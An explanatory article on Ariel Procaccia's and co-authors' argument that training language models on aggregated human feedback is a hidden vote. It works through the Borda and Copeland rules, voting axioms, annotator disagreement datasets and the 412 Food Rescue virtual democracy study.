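# Ariel Procaccia's argument that aggregating human feedback for AI is a social choice problem

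## Human feedback, voting theory and Procaccia's route from one to the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes how a language model behaves after its initial training on text. People compare the model's responses to the same prompt, and developers then train the model towards the kind of response those people preferred. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard University, argues with various co-authors that when the people comparing responses disagree, the method amounts to a vote, and that developers usually hold this vote without saying which voting rule they use. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Procaccia co-wrote, sets out the mathematics behind the claim.

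### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My father is 82 and has started drifting out of his lane. Should I take his car keys?" The model might produce three responses: *Take the keys* (do it today, because other people on the road are at risk), *Test first* (book a driving assessment and abide by the result) and *Let him decide* (he is an adult with a valid licence). The prompt and the numbers below are illustrative.

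RLHF starts with developers recruiting annotators to compare responses. An annotator sees the prompt with two of the responses and picks the better one. If the prompt were an arithmetic problem, nearly all annotators would pick the same response, and any disagreement would come from mistakes. On this prompt, they will disagree because their priorities differ. One annotator cares most about the safety of strangers, another about an old man's independence.

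In the second step developers turn the pile of choices into a reward model, a function that gives each response a numerical score. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which is an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two responses, $r$ is the score, and $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$. The probability that the annotator prefers $y$ is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if $y$ scores 1 point higher, and about 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

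Fitting the model means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise a loss, summed over all comparisons, in which $y^+$ is the response the annotator picked and $y^-$ the one the annotator passed over:

$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

Each recorded choice raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and raises it most when the current scores make that choice look unlikely. The fit settles where these adjustments balance. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer *Take the keys* to *Test first*, and there are no other data, *Take the keys* ends up $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, above *Test first*. The gap would be the same if all 100 annotators were undecided and each picked *Take the keys* three times in five, so the fit can't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. The usual interpretation of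 the method, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, is closer to the second case, because it treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for all prompts. It therefore also scores prompts and responses that no annotator saw, which is its purpose.

The third step is to train the language model itself. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and write it $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that does best on

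$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. If training reaches the optimum exactly, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$.

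That exponential can turn a 60–40 division among people into something close to a single answer for every user. Suppose the original model gave each of the two responses with the 0.41 gap half the time. With $\beta=1$, the trained model gives *Take the keys* 60% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With $\beta=5$ it gives that response 88% of the time, and with $\beta=10$ it does so 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify seemingly minor errors in the reward model in the same way.

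### Voters, rules and axioms

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine the preferences of many people into one collective decision. It starts from a set of voters and a set of options. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, and a voting rule is a function that takes in all the rankings and returns a winner or a collective ranking. To carry this over to RLHF, read "annotator" for voter and "response" for option, and treat the order of the reward model's scores as the collective ranking. (The fit is loose in places. No annotator ranks every response a language model could write, so the data are a thin sample of comparisons.)

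Theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are required properties stated precisely enough to prove whether a rule has them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), another paper Procaccia co-wrote, gives two examples. Monotonicity requires that moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it. Consistency requires that if two separate electorates choose the same option, the combined electorate chooses it too.

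Under the Borda count, with $m$ options, each voter gives $m-k$ points to the option in position $k$, so an option earns one point for every option that the voter ranks below it. An option's score is the sum of its points across voters. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

The rules can disagree on ordinary preferences. Suppose 60 annotators rank the responses about the car keys in the order *Take the keys*, *Test first*, *Let him decide*, while the other 40 rank them *Test first*, *Let him decide*, *Take the keys*.

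| Response | Rank among the 60 | Rank among the 40 | Borda points | Contests won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Take the keys* | 1st | 3rd | 120 | 2 |
| *Test first* | 2nd | 1st | 140 | 1 |
| *Let him decide* | 3rd | 2nd | 40 | 0 |

Copeland picks *Take the keys*, which beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Borda picks *Test first*, which nobody ranks last. Both results are calculated correctly, and the choice of rule determines whether the majority of 60 or the strong objection of the other 40 counts for more.

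The Borda order can also be found by averaging each response's share of preferences against each rival. *Test first* has 40% against *Take the keys* and 100% against *Let him decide*, an average of 70%; *Take the keys* averages 60% and *Let him decide* 20%. These averages are the Borda points divided by 200. The count therefore needs only pairwise percentages, which can be estimated from annotators' comparisons without full rankings. Borda in particular comes up in discussions of RLHF for this reason, and because under idealised conditions the fitted reward model puts responses in the same order.

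### Procaccia and virtual democracy

Procaccia came to human feedback from voting theory. He holds the Alfred and Rebecca Lin chair in computer science at Harvard. Harvard SEAS's *Ariel Procaccia named ACM Fellow* places his research at the intersection of artificial intelligence, algorithmic fairness and computational social choice, the branch of computer science that deals with voting and other collective decisions. His applied projects include Spliddit, a website that divides rent among flatmates who value the rooms differently, and methods for picking the members of citizens' assemblies by lot. In the Harvard SEAS interview *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making?*, he describes the common thread as "define fairness precisely, then build algorithms that bring that definition to life". His publication list includes papers on AI alignment from 2024 onwards, alongside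 work on elections, redistricting and fair division.

He is also a Visiting Researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his Foresight Institute profile. Meta has an interest in the subject because it builds language models, and his papers criticise the usual ways of training them and propose others. The 2026 survey's author line lists only Harvard as Procaccia's affiliation, and lists Google Research for his co-author Daniel Halpern.

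A line of work called virtual democracy preceded the alignment papers. It simulates voting on decisions that come up far too often for real votes. In *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture for a Harvard course, Procaccia (2026) divides the process into data collection, learning and aggregation. People first answer questions about sample cases. An algorithm then learns a separate model of each person's preferences. When a new case arises, each model predicts how its person would rank the options, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.

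The first two steps look a lot like RLHF. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, each person compares pairs of options, and each option $x$ is a list of features. The algorithm fits a list of weights $w_i$ for each person $i$, so that the probability of that person preferring $x$ to $x'$ is $\Phi(w_i \cdot (x - x'))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry with a slightly different S-shaped curve. The important difference is that virtual democracy fits a separate model for each person and puts disagreements between people to a vote, whereas standard RLHF fits one model to everybody's comparisons.

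### The vote at 412 Food Rescue

The main test of virtual democracy took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that will take it. Staff dispatchers chose each recipient by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations in a day. They tended to choose whatever was convenient, and 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The choice involves a conflict of values, because sending food to the neediest places can mean longer drives for volunteers, while sending it to the nearest places favours wealthier areas, where many donors are.

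Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year: 3 employees (everyone who oversaw the matching), 6 donors, 8 recipient organisations and 6 volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "which of these two organisations should get the donation?". The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate, access to food and weeks since their last delivery. Fifteen participants then each wrote a scoring rule and compared it with the model learned from their answers. Ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

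When a donation came in, each of the 23 models ranked all the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. The researchers chose Borda because it is simple and tolerates mistakes in the predicted rankings. In his lecture, Procaccia presents the second reason as a theorem, in a version he labels "very informal". The theorem assumes that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true ranking, and that a particular ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, two options whose true Borda scores are far enough apart are unlikely to switch places.

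Some votes counted more than others. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged the weights participants proposed. Each group received its share of 100 votes and split them evenly among its members.

| Group | Participants | Votes for the group | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
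| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

An employee's ranking thus counted for about eight times as much as a donor's. Some would call that unfair, but people could learn about it without reverse-engineering the software.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 to see what the vote would have chosen. The median distance from donor to recipient was 5.5 miles, against 6.15 miles for the dispatchers' actual choices. The algorithm also spread the donations more widely, with a Gini index of 42 against 68 for the dispatchers, on a scale where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one organisation gets them all. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of about 5%.

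These figures come from a simulation and need careful interpretation. The algorithm spread food more evenly than the dispatchers did, but picking recipients at random spread it more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32. The better evidence that participants' values made a difference is that the algorithm sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, against 18.3% under the dispatchers. The study compared Borda with human dispatchers and random selection but with no other voting rule, so it doesn't show whether a rule such as Copeland would have done better or worse.

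The case does offer the later argument an example of a vote whose parts were all visible. The researchers named the rule, explained it to participants in a workshop and in interviews, and asked what they thought of it. Three participants had trouble thinking of an alternative, so the group consented to the rule more than they chose it. The software showed the dispatcher twelve recommended recipients, each with its Borda score and its average rank in each group, and left the final decision to the dispatcher. One volunteer noticed from the group averages that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because many people had made it together, but she trusted the organisation less. An annotator on the losing side in RLHF can't see this kind of breakdown, because the comparisons are used directly to fit a single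 model and nobody picks a rule in a separate step.

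## The claim that fitting a reward model is a hidden vote

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argued that learning a reward function from people's comparisons is a problem of preference aggregation, and so largely belongs to social choice theory. Procaccia co-wrote that paper and a 2026 survey that makes the same case at more length. The argument rests on four premises: annotators often disagree because they want different things, not because some of them have made mistakes; a reward model with one score per response has to settle those disagreements somehow; it does so using an old voting rule; and the comparisons can't show that this rule is the right one.

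### Why annotators disagree

Fitting one set of scores to everybody's choices makes sense if the annotators are all estimating the same quantity, because their errors then tend to cancel. Ge and colleagues argue that alignment is different because people "can have legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". How often people differ for these reasons is an empirical question.

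In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' choices in two datasets that had previously published only a combined label for each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

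They then sorted samples of the divergent pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Errors in a response played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, so they explain only a minority. The most common cause, at 38% and 44%, was the length of the response. This supports the premise, since someone who prefers a 53-word answer to a 356-word one isn't wrong. It also makes the premise a little less important, because users can ask for short answers and society doesn't need a collective position on length. The question about the father's car keys is harder because a user who gets the answer he likes may endanger other people.

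Studies designed to look for deeper conflict have found evidence of it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered two-thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversy. People who ask about different things will rate models differently, so the informative cases are those where several people typed the same prompt. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Differences between people persisted even when the prompt was the same. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

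Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, to nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant picked one of four responses, some of which the researchers had curated to express opposing values: traditional against secular, or security against self-expression. In every country, the typical participant was near the middle, with substantial numbers on each side. Because the researchers built the contrast into the responses, the result shows that people divide when given the choice, but not how often an ordinary pair of responses offers that choice.

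People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 44 that were exact repeats, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no opinion at all (one annotator gave the same "Hello" and its reply 10, 50 and 100) and 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. A slider probably exaggerates the problem, because it is harder to use consistently than a choice between two responses. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, and dropping the least consistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some apparent conflicts of value therefore reflect neither different values nor mistakes about a shared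 truth, but fitting a reward model still counts the ratings of annotators with no view as votes.

Halpern and colleagues concede that the standard method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Judging by the two datasets of ordinary requests, their argument applies to roughly a quarter to two-fifths of comparisons, and to fewer if differences in taste over length and layout don't count.

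### One score for everybody

A standard reward model takes in a prompt and a response, but no information about who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on applying to college. Most of these students find other information more helpful than information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. The reward model could not give the information one score for rich students and another for poor ones.

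Reward models that give each response a single score often fail to reflect disagreement between people, though they could do so by giving the two responses similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their two datasets and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. The gap between the two scores was about as large when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

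Developers could use reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a mix of comparisons, some by annotators judging helpfulness and others by annotators judging harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. A standard reward model trained on the same mix gave the higher score to the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. When the researchers instead scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, that figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Scoring by the bottom 1% is also a way of settling conflicts, and it gives a lot of power to whoever objects most, but the researchers chose it openly.

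### The Borda theorem

To see which rule the standard fit follows, take one prompt and suppose that developers form each comparison by drawing two responses independently from a distribution $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, with a response tying against itself. The Borda score of $y$ is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\right]$$

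If $D$ makes every response equally likely, $B$ gives the same order as the ordinary Borda count. The theorem is that if each response can take any score, and the scores $r^*$ minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over the whole population, then $r^*(y)>r^*(y')$ exactly when $B(y)>B(y')$.

The proof is short. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic curve. Raising the score of $y$ slightly changes the loss at the rate

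$$D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\right]$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\right]$$

The best fit matches each response's overall win rate, though it can be wrong about particular pairs. The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of $r^*(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

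The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 2009, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for human feedback.

In the car keys example, if annotators compare only *Take the keys* and *Test first*, the majority of 60 to 40 puts *Take the keys* about 0.41 ahead. If *Let him decide* is added and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit puts *Test first* about 0.31 ahead of *Take the keys*, although nobody has changed their mind about either. *Test first* gains because everyone prefers it to *Let him decide*, while 40 annotators prefer *Let him decide* to *Take the keys*.

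How much *Test first* gains depends on $D$. It leads only if *Let him decide* makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. The candidates usually come from a language model, which therefore influences the result. A response that the model never generates can't win or affect the contest between the others. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from models in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

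The theorem's other conditions are demanding too. It assumes unlimited comparisons, but annotators compare only a tiny sample of what a model could write. It also assumes that each response's score can be set freely and independently, which isn't true of a neural network, because its scores all depend on the same parameters. And if one response wins every comparison, no finite set of scores is best, because the loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty for large scores, which leaves the Borda order intact. They also checked the theorem in a toy experiment in which each option was a number between 0 and 1, and the fitted scores tracked the Borda count closely. For a real reward model, Borda is best treated as the rule that training tends towards, which the fitted scores may not follow exactly.

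Developers can also change the voting rule without changing the loss function. Several annotators often judge the same pair, and developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. Every $P(y \succ z)$ then becomes 1 or 0, and a response's average win rate becomes the share of head-to-head contests it wins, so the fitted reward model ranks responses by the Copeland rule. In the car keys example, that step alone changes the winner from *Test first* to *Take the keys*, though an engineer could easily regard it as cleaning the data.

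Borda is still a defensible rule, because it favours responses that are broadly acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Its critics reply that this rewards blandness. A more famous complaint is that Borda violates Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the collective choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two, as it does when *Let him decide* enters. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin argues that this requirement is too strict, because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version of it together with several other axioms.

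But annotators can gain under Borda by misreporting their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose 21 of the 60 annotators who want *Take the keys* falsely put *Test first* in last place. *Test first* drops from 140 points to 119, and *Take the keys* wins with 120. Annotators who see a few random pairs and never learn the totals would find this hard to organise, but a group that cared about one topic and knew how the reward model is fitted could try it.

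### What the comparisons leave open

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, describe fitting a reward model to diverse data as "a rather intransparent form of preference aggregation". In their example of how much can depend on the aggregation rule, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

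| Rule | How it reaches a result | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A gets 20 points, B 24 and C 25 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A; the rule reverses the narrowest of these, A over B | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules. A Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairwise choices gives A a score of about −0.17, B 0.06 and C 0.12, so C wins, as it does under Borda. The fit also gives B a 49% chance of beating C, although 13 of the 23 voters (57%) prefer B. Policy training then widens the gap. If the original model gave the three responses equally often, training with $\beta=10$ yields C 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%, even though C leads the Borda count by only one point. If each pair were instead decided by majority vote before fitting,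 each option would win one contest and lose one, so all three scores would be equal and training would leave the model unchanged.

These 23 voters have given complete rankings, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. We also can't judge the rules by which one picks the response that does people the most good on average, because comparisons don't contain that information, as Halpern and colleagues show.

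Suppose each annotator has private scores for two responses and chooses between them with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A quarter of the annotators favour $y$ by 2.94 points, and the rest favour $y'$ by 0.62. The first group picks $y$ about 95% of the time and the second about 35% of the time, so overall $y$ wins

$$0.25 \times 0.95 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 50\%$$

of comparisons. A population in which nobody cared either way would produce the same figure. Yet average welfare favours $y$, by $0.25 \times 2.94 - 0.75 \times 0.62 \approx 0.27$. Swap the names of the two responses and the win rate is still 50%, while average welfare now favours $y'$. The trouble is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens out for strong preferences. Going from a mild preference to a strong one changes an annotator's choices a good deal, but going from strong to desperate hardly changes them.

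Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for annotators who always pick the response they like better. For any learning method and any number of comparisons, there are populations for which the method fails to order the responses by average utility. They also show that the standard fit gets the order right if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant information than about whatever would replace it.

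Collecting more information from each annotator can recover some of what is missing. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator instead of one are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each type is. The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Someone who knew everyone's scores perfectly would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. A measure called Nash welfare multiplies the scores instead, so for one person from each half, the first response gets 4 and the second gets 3.

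## Why Procaccia judges alignment methods by voting axioms

If the comparisons can't show which voting rule is right, developers need another way to judge the rules. Accuracy, the usual test of an estimate, doesn't help when annotators disagree about values, because there are then no correct scores to estimate. Ge and colleagues therefore propose judging methods by axioms, an approach that became prominent through Arrow's 1951 work on voting.

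The paper concentrates on two axioms. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the collective ranking places that response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. Because a reward model can't produce every ranking, this second axiom applies only when it can produce that one.

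Borda satisfies the unanimity axiom but not the majority axiom. In the car keys example, the ranking of the 60 agrees with the majority on every pair, but Borda puts *Test first* on top. This could just as well count against the majority axiom, which is much easier to dispute than unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, doubt that the majority axiom is always desirable. If annotators form two blocs, it makes the result jump from one bloc's ranking to the other's when a bloc's share crosses 50%, where many people would want a compromise.

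### How a reward model can overrule everybody

A reward model that can give each response any score ranks responses as Borda does and so respects unanimity, but a real reward model can't set each score independently because its scores depend on shared parameters. Ge and colleagues study a simple version of this restriction. Each response is a list of features, the reward model is a list of weights $\theta$, and a response's score is the weighted sum of its features. This resembles freezing a language model's internal representation of each response and training only a final layer. Each annotator also ranks responses by their own weights, which the developers don't know.

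Their theorem covers any loss function $\ell$ that assigns a loss of $\ell(r(y^-)-r(y^+))$ to each comparison, provided that $\ell$ takes some value below $\ell(0)$ and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. For every such loss, there are responses and annotators for which the best fit violates both axioms. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions, as do the hinge and exponential losses common elsewhere in machine learning.

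The proof starts from three core responses, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$, each described by two features. Suppose, for illustration, that the features are firmness and tact, and that 60 annotators rank the responses $a, b, c$ while 40 rank them $c, b, a$. Then 60% prefer $b$ to $c$ and 60% prefer $a$ to $b$, so the best fit has equal gaps between the responses' scores. Firmness alone can produce both gaps because it rises by 1 at each step. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives firmness a weight of about 0.27 and tact a weight of 0.

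Suppose we now add a near-copy of each response. The 60 like firmness but care four times as much about tact, while the 40 dislike firmness and don't care about tact.

| Response | Firmness | Tact | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| $a'$ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| $b'$ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
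| $c'$ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 100 annotators prefer $c'$ to $c$, the 60 because it is more tactful and the 40 because it is less firm. The fitted reward model still scores $c$ higher. Its weights are now about 0.22 for firmness and 0.09 for tact, so $c'$ loses 0.022 for being less firm and gains only 0.005 for being more tactful. To rank this pair correctly, the model would need a weight on tact more than twice its weight on firmness, which would spoil the fit on the twelve comparisons between the $a$, $b$ and $c$ groups. Ranking the pair wrongly gives a loss barely higher than a tie would, because the two responses are so similar.

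The majority axiom fails here as well. The ranking of the 60 agrees with the majority on every pair, and it is attainable because their own weights produce it, but the fit swaps the last two responses.

### A voting rule for reward models

An obvious repair is to penalize the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency, but also that every linear rule that uses only majorities violates unanimity in some cases. In their example, one of nine responses beats all the others by majority, yet no weights can rank it first because its features lie between theirs. Whichever response the rule ranks above it, there are five annotators who produce exactly the same majorities but all prefer the majority winner to that response.

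A rule that satisfies both axioms therefore needs to know which pairs are unanimous. The paper's remedy, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works like this:

1. Count how many head-to-head majority contests each response wins, which is its Copeland score.
2. Find the pairs on which the annotators are unanimous, and exclude every ranking that reverses one of them.
3. Go through the responses from the highest Copeland score down, and give first place to the first response that some set of weights could put there.
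4. Keep that placing and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on to the end.

Checking whether suitable weights exist means solving a small linear program, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. In the example above, the rule returns the ranking of the 60, with $c'$ correctly above $c$. The rule always puts a response first if a majority ranks it first, and moving the winner up in somebody's ranking never makes it lose. But it fails consistency, because two groups that produce the same ranking separately may produce a different one together.

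The method needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of unanimous pairs, not full rankings. Developers could estimate both from samples, though I expect the list to be fragile in practice, since one careless click can remove a pair from it. Ge and colleagues present the work as a way to understand and compare methods, and say they weren't trying to outperform existing RLHF.

### Near-duplicate responses

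Unanimity concerns how a rule treats a fixed set of responses, but the set itself is also a matter of chance, because language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposed an axiom called robustness to approximate clones. A method satisfies it if adding a response nearly identical to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and hardly changes any other score. The standard fit fails this test because of its link to Borda.

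If we add a copy of B to the previous section's example, and the 23 voters split evenly between the two copies, each copy gains 11.5 points from its contest with the other. C gains only 10 points from the new copy, because 10 voters prefer C to B and 13 prefer B.

| Response | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 32 |
| B | 24 | 35.5 |
| Copy of B | – | 35.5 |
| C | 25 | 35 |

The winner changes from C to B, although nobody has changed their mind. Policy training enlarges the effect. Suppose the original model gave the three answers equally often, counting both wordings of B as one answer. With $\beta=10$, adding the copy cuts C's share of the trained model's answers from 62% to 40% and raises B's from 35% to 49%. Anyone who can add responses to the comparison data could exploit this by submitting paraphrases.

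Procaccia and colleagues repair the failure by giving crowded responses less weight. They treat responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and define $w(y)$ as the share of the space that is nearer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$$

plus a small penalty for large scores. If A, B and C originally had equal weights, the two copies of B now share B's weight. C's two defeats by B then count no more than the single defeat did before, and C wins again.

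The researchers also tested the method on answers that language models had written to one prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding clones changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. The test was small, and the guarantee depends on a good measure of similarity. A measure based on shared words, for example, could treat "Take his keys" and "Don't take his keys" as clones even though they are opposite answers.

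### Larger models and real data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can also fail for reward models moderately richer than linear ones, which matters because the reward models in use are neural networks. It can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. The counterexamples need only three annotators and two features, but they use more responses as the reward model becomes more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

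They attribute the failure to a limit on the model's weights. Disagreement among annotators stops the weights from growing indefinitely, so the fit prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are the common kinds and those between very different responses. This suggests changing the data instead of the voting rule. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison differ by the same amount. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under these conditions.

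Halpern and colleagues concede that large groups of annotators are unlikely to agree unanimously, but they defend the axiom as a minimum that every standard voting rule meets. Hollender and Kraiczy offer a more practical case, in which the voters are a few written principles. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, a reward model trained on those three judgments ought to score it higher.

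Experiments give some idea of how often the failures occur. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) used data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted linear reward models to samples of 500 such groups and counted the pairs the models put in the wrong order. Their method, LP3, searches for weights that violate as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible.

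| Features per response | Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| 768 | LP3 | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| 500 | Bradley–Terry | 3.34% | 26.35% |
| 500 | LP3 | 5.07% | 16.12% |
| 150 | Bradley–Terry | 8.34% | 31.40% |
| 150 | LP3 | 9.26% | 28.17% |

Overruling everybody was thus uncommon but not negligible, while overruling a majority was routine. LP3 did much better with the full set of features, but with fewer features it reversed more unanimous pairs than Bradley–Terry. The percentages describe the same pairs the researchers used for fitting, so they don't measure how either method would handle new responses. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 iterations, which may have made it look worse. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect set of weights in Ge and colleagues' proof,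 but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

### Arrow's theorem and the trained policy

Axioms can also conflict. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a collective ranking and satisfies both unanimity and independence must let one person dictate the result. Independence is the requirement that Borda violates when *Let him decide* is added. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied impossibility results of this kind to RLHF. He concluded that no unique voting protocol can align AI systems universally, and that aligning a system with everyone's values will always violate some private ethical preferences of an individual user.

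This rules out a perfect method, but some methods are still better than others. Conitzer and colleagues point to the large literature on what becomes possible when Arrow's conditions are weakened. Borda and Copeland both give up independence and keep unanimity, and Ge and colleagues' rule satisfies both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. Mishra's own recommendations include making developers use transparent voting rules, which fits well with Procaccia's position.

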